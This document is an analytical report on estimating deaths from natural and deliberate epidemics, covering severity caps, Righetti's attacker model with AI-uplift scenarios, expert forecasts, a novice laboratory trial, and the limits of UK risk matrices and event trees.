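Some decisions require an average, such as whether extra vaccine factories would be worth their cost. To make that judgment, *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) uses the curve from Marani and colleagues and the frequency of epidemics over the latest 20 years, and caps the intensity at 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The cap comes from the highest credible estimate of deaths in the 1918 pandemic, 100 million over three years. At today's population, the cap equals about 140 million deaths a year.

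They did not discard the probability above the cap but counted it at the cap, like the last column of the worked example. Their results, in billions of dollars a year, show how much the choice matters:

| Cap on intensity | Loss from deaths | Lost output and schooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main cap | 339 | 155 | 494 |
| Main cap | 519 | 193 | 712 |
| Twice the main cap | 640 | 197 | 836 |
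| No cap below human extinction | 1,283 | 204 | 1,486 |

Removing the cap more than doubles the total, almost entirely because of additional deaths. Economic losses barely change because Glennerster and colleagues estimate that output falls much less than in proportion to deaths. The total is also sensitive to the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the weight given to future losses shrinks. Lowering it from 4 to 2 percent raises the total to $2.1 trillion.

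Without the allowance for rising incomes, the main estimate is equivalent to about 240,000 deaths a year. This is a third of the figure from Fan and colleagues, although theirs covers only influenza. Glennerster and colleagues say the gap exists partly because earlier studies used longer histories, which give less weight to medical progress.

Glennerster and colleagues describe their cap as conservative, meaning it keeps the estimated losses low. That suits their purpose, because factories worth building under a low estimate are also worth building under a higher one. The cap is less suitable for judging how bad a pandemic could be, because it assumes that the worst case has already happened. The same rule, applied to influenza in 1917, would have capped pandemic deaths at 8 per 10,000 people. The pandemic that began the next year killed at least 13 times that share.

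Starting in 1600 also leaves out earlier and worse events. By the estimates that Cirillo and Taleb collected, an epidemic that killed the same share of humanity as the Black Death would kill about 2.7 billion people today. The 1918 influenza was therefore not the worst pandemic in history, although modern medicine makes plague much less dangerous now.

### What the studies imply for one epidemic

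To estimate the harm from a deliberate epidemic, Righetti converted figures from several of these sources to average deaths per epidemic. Most averages were between 1 and 4.5 million, though the one based on the work of Fan, Jamison and Summers was much higher. When Righetti excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. Similarly, lowering the cap in the worked example from 1 billion to 100 million deaths reduces the mean from 3.2 million to 1 million.

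Righetti settled on an average of 2.5 million deaths, with a 90 percent range of 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti labels the lower end as Ebola, although the West African epidemic killed only about 11,000 people. The upper end is below the 20 million excess deaths that Righetti attributes to COVID-19.

A log-normal curve with this range has a mean of about 2.7 million deaths, close to the 3.2 million in the worked example with a cap of 1 billion. But the worked example has a much lower median (about 40,000 deaths, compared with 1 million) and a much higher chance of more than 100 million deaths (about 1 in 150, compared with 1 in 2,000). Reporting the exceedance curve, with its floor and cap, would show this difference, which the mean alone would hide.

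### Whether natural pandemics are a fair proxy

These estimates come almost entirely from natural epidemics. Righetti considers them a suitable proxy because no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so there is no direct evidence. The proxy can apply only to severity, because how often new diseases emerge from animals is not evidence of how often people will try to start an epidemic or succeed.

Even for severity, the proxy could be wrong in either direction. Righetti notes that attackers may be limited to diseases they can make, which may not be the most harmful ones. But they would also be trying to cause harm, so the mildest outcomes would be less likely than in nature.

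These two effects can cancel out in the average but still change the rest of the curve. In the worked example, suppose intent raises the floor from 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and limited ability lowers the cap from 100 million to 10 million. The mean stays at exactly 1 million, but the median rises from about 39,000 to 331,000. An average based on natural pandemics could therefore be right for deliberate ones even if the rest of the curve was wrong.

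Another weakness is that the sizes Marani and colleagues used come from epidemics before 1945 that were not ended by vaccines or effective treatments. These sizes may be a reasonable guide to a new disease in its first months, when neither exists, but they are a worse guide to a disease that already has a vaccine, or to a country with good hospitals.

Righetti checked the historical estimates against a forecasting survey, which also points to a thinner tail. The forecasters, especially the subject-matter experts, thought a human-caused epidemic was far less likely to kill more than 100 million people than the history of natural epidemics implies. On the curve from Marani and colleagues, an epidemic large enough to detect and lasting two years has a little under a 1 percent chance of killing that many. Righetti suggests the experts may think it is much harder to cause such an epidemic deliberately.

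That is a good reason to lower the odds, because the experts may know of practical obstacles that a record of natural diseases cannot reflect. But nobody can check their judgement against past cases, and small differences in such low odds greatly change the expected toll of an epidemic. A 1-in-100 chance of 100 million deaths adds 1 million to that toll, while a 1-in-1,000 chance adds 100,000, which is still more than twice the median toll in the worked example.

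## Combining severity with likelihood when AI assists the attacker

Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths describes an epidemic that has already taken off. Estimating the expected harm also requires knowing how often someone would start such an epidemic and how much AI would change that frequency.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a paper on measuring misuse risks from AI on a common scale, applies the standard formula of attempt rate, success rate and severity to both cyberattacks and biological attacks. However, it gives no values for the attempt rate or severity of biological attacks, so the formula cannot yet estimate deaths from them. Righetti estimated every factor, but only for a scenario in which one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. The estimate excludes governments, larger groups and contained attacks.

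### Righetti's six parameters

The model multiplies six numbers to estimate deaths per year:

- the number of people with enough education and money to make an attempt
- the share of them who could succeed in the laboratory
- the share of those who would also succeed outside it, where the police or some practical problem might stop them
- the share who would actually try in a given year
- the chance that an attack takes off
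- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti's summary table labels the third number as the share who would be caught, but the calculation uses it as the share who would not be caught.

The first four numbers differ between three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. For the first group, Righetti's central estimates are that 20 percent could succeed at the laboratory work and that 65 percent of those could also succeed at the steps outside the laboratory, which leaves about 20,000 people. Roughly 0.3 in a million of them would try each year, so the group has about a 0.6 percent annual chance of producing an attack. The other two groups are much larger, but Righetti considers their members less capable and less likely to try, so together they add only about 0.2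 percentage points.

These figures imply about one attack every 125 years. If one in five attacks causes an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic is about 0.16 percent a year, close to the 0.15 percent that Righetti reports.

Righetti then considers two ways future AI could change the result. In the first, AI raises the share of science graduates who could succeed in the laboratory from 1 to 11 percent and gives competent help with planning. Success in the laboratory doubles among trained biologists and rises tenfold among people without a science degree. Righetti also doubles the attempt rate among everyone except the trained biologists, because people may be more willing to try something they expect to work. In the second scenario, AI or another technology also makes the agent itself more dangerous, so that attacks take off more often and kill more people when they do.

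Neither scenario allows for new safeguards. The ranges in brackets are Righetti's 90 percent ranges.

| | Baseline | AI helps more people succeed | AI also worsens the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of take-off per attack | 20% (10 to 40%) | 20% (10 to 40%) | 30% (10 to 60%) |
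| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15 to 12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17 to 14.6%) |
| Deaths if an attack takes off | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | 10 million (0.1 to 100 million) |
| Reported deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

### Where the 20 percent comes from

Righetti counts an attack as having taken off if it kills at least 10,000 people. The 20 percent comes from multiplying three rougher guesses: a 40 percent chance that at least one agent within such a person's reach could cause an epidemic, a 50 percent chance that the attacker would choose the right one, and an 80 percent chance that it would then spread despite countermeasures. The result is 16 percent, which Righetti rounds up.

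The 80 percent figure applies to a disease that spreads well. In the earlier calculation, which assumed ten first cases and uneven spreading, the chance of a sustained epidemic was 83 percent with a reproduction number of 2 but 23 percent with one of 1.1.

The 40 percent is the weakest of the three guesses. When Righetti and others surveyed experts and forecasters on whether such an agent exists, the answers clustered near yes and near no. The chance of take-off would be 40 percent for someone certain that one exists and zero for someone certain that none does. Twenty percent is a reasonable estimate for someone who can't tell which group is right, but the true rate may be close to zero or 40 percent. Righetti based the estimate largely on private conversations with experts and withheld some details as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders cannot check it.

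### Why 0.15 percent of 2.5 million is not 2,000

Multiplying the baseline chance of an epidemic (0.0015) by the deaths it would cause (2,500,000) gives 3,750 deaths a year. Righetti reports 2,000. The figures differ because they are different kinds of average.

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each of which picked a value for every parameter from its range and multiplied the values together. The reported 2,000 is the median result, but 2.5 million is close to the mean of its range, which has a median of about 1 million. Using the median for both factors gives 0.0015 × 1,000,000, or 1,500 deaths a year, which is closer to the published figure. Rounding probably explains most of the remaining difference.

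This matters because expected harm is a mean. A log-normal curve with a median of 2,000 deaths a year and Righetti's reported range has a mean of about 8,000. The same rough method gives means of about 58,000 and 210,000 for the two AI scenarios. Righetti calls the published figures expected deaths, but they are about a quarter of the expected harm the model implies.

Each mean is about four times its median, so the ratios between scenarios are about the same with either measure. A government can use either to judge whether AI multiplies the risk by seven or by two, but it should use the mean to compare the risk with road deaths or with the cost of a safeguard.

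### What AI changes

Dividing the reported deaths per year by the yearly chance of an epidemic gives the implied severity, which is about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic in both the baseline and the first AI scenario, and about 4 million in the second. The first scenario therefore raises expected harm sevenfold entirely by making an epidemic more likely. Compared with the first scenario, the second raises the likelihood by only a quarter but triples the severity.

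In the first scenario, the number of people who could succeed rises elevenfold, but likelihood rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Part of the sevenfold rise depends on the assumption that people become more willing to try, and no test of an AI model's knowledge can measure that willingness. If attempt rates stayed at their baseline values, likelihood would rise a little more than fourfold.

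Because the model multiplies its parameters, each change has a larger effect when others have already happened. Righetti found that the model gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year if only laboratory success among science graduates rises, to about 10 percent, and fewer than 33,000 if only their attempt rate rises, to one in a million. If both rise, it gives more than 100,000.

Tripling the severity of an epidemic adds about 4,000 expected deaths a year at the baseline likelihood, but 28,000 once AI has raised the likelihood to 1.05 percent. An AI company that tests separately for help to beginners and for help making an agent more harmful could therefore find two modest risks and miss the much larger risk they create together.

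Kempkey and colleagues judged AI more likely to raise the attempt and success rates than severity, but they caution that they judged only the direction of each change, not its size. A small chance of higher severity can therefore still matter. If the second scenario had a one-in-ten chance of following the first, it would add 3,800 deaths a year to the average, nearly twice the baseline.

### How often smaller attacks would have to happen

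The contained attack in the earlier example killed 200 people. Attacks of that size would have to happen ten times a year to match the baseline of 2,000 deaths a year, or 70 times a year to match the first AI scenario. In the baseline scenario, an epidemic happens only about once in 670 years.

Nothing in the record comes close to ten such attacks a year. According to figures Righetti cites, biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019. Righetti also expects a society to respond after the first few large attacks, which would make that rate hard to sustain. One exception is a very large release by a group with far more resources than a lone attacker, which could kill as many people as a pandemic without the agent spreading from person to person.

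The same uplift can have very different consequences. Suppose a contained attack that kills 200 people happens once a decade, an average of 20 deaths a year. If AI makes such an attack seven times as likely, the average rises by 120 deaths a year. In Righetti's model, the same sevenfold increase adds 12,000 deaths a year.

The two risks would look very different to the public. Ten attacks a year would be in the news almost every month, and people could see whether safeguards were reducing them. With a yearly chance of 0.15 percent, there is about a 93 percent chance of no epidemic of this kind in the next fifty years, so a long period without one would be weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

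### Whether a worse weapon attracts fewer attackers

The model treats the attempt rate and the number of deaths as independent, but the harm a weapon can do may affect who wants to use it. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible. They often want attention for a cause, which they can get with simpler weapons. A contagious disease could also spread to the attackers' families and supporters. Righetti cites evidence that al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread. Even after COVID-19 demonstrated what a pandemic can do, biological weapons apparently did not become more attractive to either group.

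If this reluctance is general, likelihood falls as severity rises, and multiplying separate estimates of the two gives too high a result. Righetti's second AI scenario makes the agent much deadlier but keeps the first scenario's attempt rates. Those rates would have to fall by about 73 percent to bring the result back from 52,000 deaths a year to 14,000.

Even strong reluctance to release a contagious agent may not offset the difference in severity. On Righetti's baseline figures, a release has a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, an average of 500,000 deaths per release. Suppose that 100 people are willing to carry out an attack that would kill 200 people, and that only one of them would be willing to release a contagious agent. If all are equally able to succeed, the expected deaths from that one release are 25 times those from the 100 smaller attacks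 combined.

The usual reply to the argument from reluctance is that it describes groups. Someone who acts alone has fewer allies to protect and no colleagues who might object, and may be more willing to kill indiscriminately. A few extremist ideologies, such as those of some doomsday cults, even treat mass death as a goal. Kempkey and colleagues add that AI can give a lone attacker adaptable guidance that once came from other people, without the risk of discovery that involving them brings. AI could therefore shift some of the ability to cause mass harm from groups to individuals who may be less reluctant to use it.

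Lone attackers usually attempt simpler plots than groups do, and many give up. Righetti estimates from past plots and surveys that each doubling of the time required roughly halves the number of people who keep trying. AI that shortened the work could therefore lead more people to persist, even if it did not change what the most determined people could achieve.

The number of people who would ever make such an attempt is very uncertain. A count of past cases suggests roughly one attempt per 100 million science graduates a year, while a comparison with other rare acts of violence suggests ten times as many. Some experts told Righetti that official records miss most plots. Government agencies with secret intelligence may be able to narrow the range, but Righetti expects further public research to reduce this uncertainty less than the others.

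### What reviewers made of the model

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The table shows the median estimates, with the medians of their 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline chance per year | 0.15% | 0.1% (0.01 to 1%) | 0.2% (0.01 to 1%) |
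| Baseline deaths per year | 2,000 | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) |
| Chance if AI helps more people succeed | 1.05% | 0.6% (0.1 to 3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08 to 4.3%) |
| Deaths in that scenario | 14,000 | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |
| Chance if AI also worsens the agent | 1.3% | Not given | 0.8% (0.09 to 7.2%) |
| Deaths in that scenario | 52,000 | Not given | 68,000 (3,000 to 1.1 million) |

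The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own, which may have biased their answers towards Righetti's. Righetti accepts this risk in order to have reviewers who understood the model. Individual answers also varied much more than the medians, and some reviewers' ranges did not overlap at all. Their uncertainty grew with each step, from a range spanning a factor of about ten for the number of potential attackers to about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 for deaths.

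In the first AI scenario, the specialists tripled their estimate of the chance of an epidemic but raised their estimate of deaths by only 40 percent, even though the scenario doesn't make epidemics milder. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so the two need not rise in proportion. Some reviewers also rejected the assumption that every attacker would cause equally severe epidemics. One expected trained biologists to do 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates.

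If that view is right, AI that mainly helps beginners would raise the number of attacks faster than the number of deaths. For example, if epidemics caused by people outside the biologists' group killed only a hundredth as many people, the first AI scenario would roughly double expected deaths instead of multiplying them by seven.

Righetti warned the reviewers about a different weakness of models with many steps. People tend to judge each step as though the attacker were an average person, which makes the final probability too low because anyone who has passed the earlier steps is likely to be unusually able and determined. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that counting only one of several ways to get through a stage also understates the chance of success.

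### A larger survey of experts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. These participants did not see Righetti's estimates. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3 percent, double the model's 0.15 percent. Righetti suggests that laboratory accidents, which the specialists' figure includes, explain part of the difference.

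The two figures also have different minimum death tolls, 100,000 in the survey and 10,000 in Righetti's estimate. This hardly matters under Righetti's assumptions, because about 95 percent of epidemics that take off kill more than 100,000 people. If deaths instead followed the heavy-tailed curve in the earlier worked example, which also starts at 10,000, only about a third of epidemics would kill that many. Righetti's 0.15 percent would then correspond to about 0.05 percent on the survey's definition, a sixth of the specialists' figure.

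The specialists' median estimate rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. By the specialists' own reasoning, the higher estimate already applied. Some might have replied that the test was a worse guide to danger than they had thought.

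If AI enabled half of non-experts to complete demanding virology work, the median specialist forecast a risk of 1.25 percent a year. This fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Righetti's AI scenarios assume no new safeguards, so they are better for judging what safeguards are worth than for predicting what will happen.

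Williams and colleagues asked only about likelihood. A 0.3 percent annual chance of more than 100,000 deaths implies at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5 percent chance implies at least 1,500, but the forecasts set no upper limit. They therefore provide little information about how far the tail extends beyond 100,000 deaths, which is the most important uncertainty in Righetti's estimate of severity.

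### A trial with 153 beginners

Written tests may be a poor guide to how well people can do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. At Active Site, a nonprofit research group, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the dangerous work. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

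Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hurt. But the group with AI tended to get further through the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

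Whether this rules out Righetti's first AI scenario depends on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The scenario assumes a rise of 10 percentage points, from 1 to 11 percent. A rise that large is still barely possible, because multiplying the trial's 6.6 percent by 2.6 gives about 17 percent, an increase of just over 10 points. But the scenario is also an elevenfold increase, and the trial makes anything close to that very unlikely for mid-2025 models.

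Putting the trial's results into Righetti's model raises the baseline risk very little. If AI made everyone except trained biologists 1.4 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by about 11 percent. At the top of the trial's range, the chance would rise by about 40 percent. The increase is small because about three-quarters of the model's baseline risk comes from trained biologists, whom Hong and colleagues did not test.

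The trial was a reasonable test of the models that existed when it began, but AI has improved greatly since then, so the result does not show how much a current model would help. Hong and colleagues also did not set out to measure how many people would attempt an attack, whether it would take off, or how many it would kill. Their result narrows one of Righetti's six parameters, for two of the three groups and only for those older models.

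### How forecasters reacted

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results before they came out. The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Forecasters in this field had earlier underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test, but here they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory.

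Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. The answers also moved closer together, but some of this agreement may be imitation because the forecasters had seen one another's predictions by then.

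The modest change is reasonable because most of the uncertainty in the forecast concerns who would attempt an attack and what would happen after a release, and the trial tested neither. The forecasters who had predicted its results most accurately did not hold very different views of the risk. Their median estimate was 0.18 percent before the results and 0.10 percent afterwards.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a stronger result in a future trial would change the risk. If 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, a fivefold uplift, the median forecast was 0.7 percent, roughly double the original estimate. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3 percent. Like Righetti, the forecasters expected risk to rise more slowly than laboratory success. They expected only about 7 percent of beginners with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial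 in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030, but their record gives little reason to rely on those figures.

### Broader forecasts from 2026

Newer surveys cover AI risks in general, so they narrow the biological estimate much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert also gave a 5 percent chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years if AI advanced rapidly, and a 1 percent chance if progress was slow.

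Nearly every epidemic in Righetti's model would kill more than 50 people but fewer than 800 million, which is less than a tenth of humanity, so neither forecast shows how likely such an epidemic is. The forecasts also cover many other causes, and for the smaller event, participants most often thought of cyberattacks and errors in essential infrastructure.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about the severity of 24 AI risks. The experts expected weapons and cyberattacks to be among the most severe if organisations and governments took no additional measures. But the survey put weapons and cyberattacks in a single category, so the rating does not distinguish a contagious disease from a poison or a computer worm. The highest of its five severity levels begins at 1 million deaths, so epidemics that killed 2.5 million and 10 million people would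 both receive the top score. The difference between them accounts for most of the additional deaths in Righetti's second AI scenario.

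## Whether standard risk tools register the difference

Governments also use five-level scales with an open-ended top level, like the one in that survey. The top level of the British government's scale for comparing national risks begins at about 1,000 deaths.

### A top band that begins at 1,001 deaths

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It plots risks on a matrix by likelihood and impact, each scored from 1 to 5. The *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) lists the number of deaths for each level of impact. The current edition appears to use the same scale, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same upper limit of 200 deaths for the middle level. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a similar matrix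 for threats to health, with higher bands, in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026).

| Impact score | Deaths, national register (2025) | Deaths, UKHSA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 0 to 40 |
| 2 | 9 to 40 | 41 to 200 |
| 3 | 41 to 200 | 201 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 201 to 1,000 | 1,001 to 5,000 |
| 5 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |

On the national scale, an attack that killed 2,000 people and an epidemic that killed 2 million would both score 5. UKHSA's scale scores them differently, but it gives 6,000 deaths the same score as 2 million.

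In the pandemic scenario in the register's 2025 edition, half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people go to hospital and 840,000 die, according to a strategy from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). That scenario and larger CBRN attacks both have an impact score of 5, but 1,001 deaths alone would be enough for an attack to score that high.

The register divides CBRN attacks into smaller, medium and larger ones, not into contained attacks and self-propagating agents. Because the details are sensitive, it shows only the average score of the scenarios in each group. Averaging scores can badly understate the harm. On deaths alone, a scenario with 100 deaths scores 3 and one with 840,000 scores 5. Their average score of 4 represents 201 to 1,000 deaths, but their average death toll is about 420,000.

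The cap also distorts how the register shows uncertainty, which appears as lines extending from each risk's position on the matrix. For a risk with the top impact score, the line can only extend downwards, so the matrix can show that a pandemic might be milder than its score but not that it might be worse.

The scenarios also exclude highly unlikely outcomes, because officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, meaning the worst version they consider plausible. This could leave out most of the expected harm from an epidemic, whose toll has a heavy tail, though it may matter little for a contained attack, whose toll is limited.

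### Why a matrix can rank rare disasters too low

Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of killing 2,000 people, and an epidemic has a 0.5 percent chance of killing 2 million. Both have an impact score of 5, but the attack scores 4 for likelihood and the epidemic only 2. The attack therefore looks more serious on the matrix, even though its expected toll is 200 deaths and the epidemic's is 10,000.

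Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 percent. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. When more severe hazards are less frequent, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random.

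Epidemics often meet that condition. If the tail is as heavy as in the earlier worked example, larger epidemics contribute more to expected harm even though they are less likely. Above 1,000 deaths, the British matrix registers the fall in likelihood but not the rise in deaths. Whenever it gives two such epidemics different ratings, it therefore puts them in the wrong order, which is worse than ranking them at random.

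The register causes a smaller distortion by giving the chance of an attack over two years and the chance of a natural disaster or accident over five. A 10 percent chance scores 4 in both cases, but it is about 5 percent a year for an attack and 2 percent a year for a natural disaster or accident.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems with risk matrices and recommends replacing them with fully quantitative methods. That would remove the bands, but assessors would still have to estimate the numbers, which are very uncertain for a new disease.

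### Whether a register needs to measure risk

Officials can reply that a register is for planning. The foreword to the UK government's *National Security Risk Assessment* (2023), the classified document behind the register, tells readers to focus on planning rather than on where risks fall on the matrix. Many emergencies also have similar consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated places and disrupted services. An ambulance service has to prepare for large numbers of patients whether the cause is a chemical leak or a bomb, and it can do so without knowing which is more likely.

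This is a good reason to have a register, but it only partly justifies the top band. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) recommends the standard scales for comparing threats accurately and deciding which to act on first. Planners also need to know how large an emergency could become. An attack that killed 2,000 people might overwhelm a region's hospitals for weeks, whereas a pandemic would, according to the guide, put health and care services under pressure for several years. Readers can see this difference in the full pandemic scenario but not in the matrix alone.

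The simplest fix is to add more levels. Each band in the 2025 register has an upper limit five times that of the band below. If the pattern continued, 2,000 deaths would still score 5, but 840,000 and 2 million would both score 9. Eleven levels would cover the whole British population. The overall score combines several kinds of harm, so the government would have to extend the other measures too. The top band for economic cost, for example, covers everything from tens of billions of pounds upwards.

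More levels would not capture the outcomes that a single scenario leaves out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* therefore call for a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and for assessments that consider prevention and mitigation as well as consequences. This is especially useful for a contagious disease, because its toll depends so much on the response. The pandemic scenario, with its 840,000 deaths, assumes no mitigation. The UK government has begun to include more scenarios, but accepted in a June 2025 update that its reforms had to go further.

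Analysts can also assess the worst outcomes separately. RAND (2024) did this for the United States, covering six threats that included nuclear war, severe pandemics and asteroid impacts. It estimated likelihood and consequences where feasible, and described the uncertainties and how each risk might change over the next decade. A separate report keeps a catastrophe from being placed in the same band as a serious accident. But officials who set budgets would still need to compare catastrophes with accidents, so the report should use the same units as the ordinary register.

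Some threats are hard to score. UKHSA judged its method unsuitable for "Disease X", a disease nobody has yet identified, although it expects such a disease would probably resemble one of its existing scenarios. The 2026 national register lists Disease X, rating its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 percent over five years. Leaving it out could make planners forget about it, but a single score makes an unknown disease look better understood than it is.

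### Event trees and attackers who adapt

An event tree has no top band. It starts with one event and splits wherever things could turn out differently. The assessor gives each branch a probability, multiplies the probabilities along each path, and estimates the deaths at the end. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone releases a contagious agent. The tree might then look like this:

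| What happens after the release | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outbreak dies out (80%) | 0.8% | 5 | 0.04 |
| It takes off, but the response controls it (15%) | 0.15% | 20,000 | 30 |
| It takes off and the response fails (5%) | 0.05% | 4 million | 2,000 |

Only 1 release in 20 leads to an uncontrolled epidemic, but that path accounts for more than 98 percent of the expected deaths. The tree shows this only because it has separate branches for take-off and the response. An assessor who stopped at the release and counted 5 deaths among the first victims would have got 0.05 expected deaths a year. The tree also supplies points for an exceedance curve, with a 0.2 percent yearly chance of more than 10,000 deaths and a 0.05 percent yearly chance of more than 1 million.

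The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a much larger event tree in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which it completed in 2006 after a presidential directive required regular assessments. Experts supplied many of the probabilities, including those for terrorists' decisions. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, advised against using the assessment in its existing form.

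The committee's main objection was that terrorists can observe defences and change their plans, while the probabilities in an event tree stay fixed. Suppose an attack on either of two cities would kill 1,000 people, and attackers are equally likely to choose each. The government can afford to reduce the toll to 100 in one city or to 700 in each. With fixed probabilities, protecting one city looks better, because the average toll is 550 deaths rather than 700. But attackers who notice the defences will choose the other city and kill 1,000 people, so protecting both is better against them.

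DHS could therefore have overestimated how much its defences reduced the risk. The committee recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent opponents with their own goals. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, built one in which the government chooses its defences, the attackers then choose their best option, and the government responds to the attack. In the two-city example, the government would compare the worst result for each defence, 1,000 deaths or 700, and choose the defence that limits deaths to 700.

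Such a model can also mislead if its assumptions about the attackers' goals are wrong, for example that they all want the highest possible death toll. Attackers may know little about the defences, and if they chose between the cities at random, the fixed tree would give the right answer. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend event trees as one useful method among several.

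Attackers have less room to adapt to some defences against contagious diseases, such as early detection and isolation, which can reduce the toll wherever an outbreak begins. Protecting one city does little good if the disease can arrive from another.

The committee also criticised DHS for normalising its results, which means reporting each risk relative to the others rather than in absolute terms. If one kind of attack accounts for 60 percent of the total risk, that share could mean 6 expected deaths a year or 6,000. A government can use the percentage to divide a fixed biodefence budget, but not to decide how large the budget should be or to compare biological attacks with chemical ones. Reporting expected deaths and the chance of very large death tolls would solve this.

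### The dispute over laboratory accidents

In 2014, just after the US government paused funding for some experiments on new potential pandemic pathogens, researchers assessed the risk of such experiments by multiplying the likelihood of a laboratory accident by its consequences. Their answers differed widely, even though this method should work better for accidents than for attacks, since an accident has no attacker who can adapt.

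Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, who worked in public health and opposed the experiments, published their estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied three factors:

Expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads widely × deaths in the resulting pandemic

"Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens" uses American records to estimate a 0.2 percent chance of an infection each year at a high-security laboratory. Earlier studies suggested a 5 to 60 percent chance that such an infection would spread widely. The paper therefore estimates that each laboratory has about a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic each year, and an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year.

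*The unacceptable risks of a man-made pandemic* (2012), by Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester, had already given a figure that sounded far more alarming. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who carried out such experiments, reached the opposite conclusion about his own laboratory in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015).

| Estimate | Event | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | One laboratory starts a pandemic | 0.01 to 0.1% a year |
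| Klotz and Sylvester | A pathogen escapes from at least one of 42 laboratories | 80% in about 13 years |
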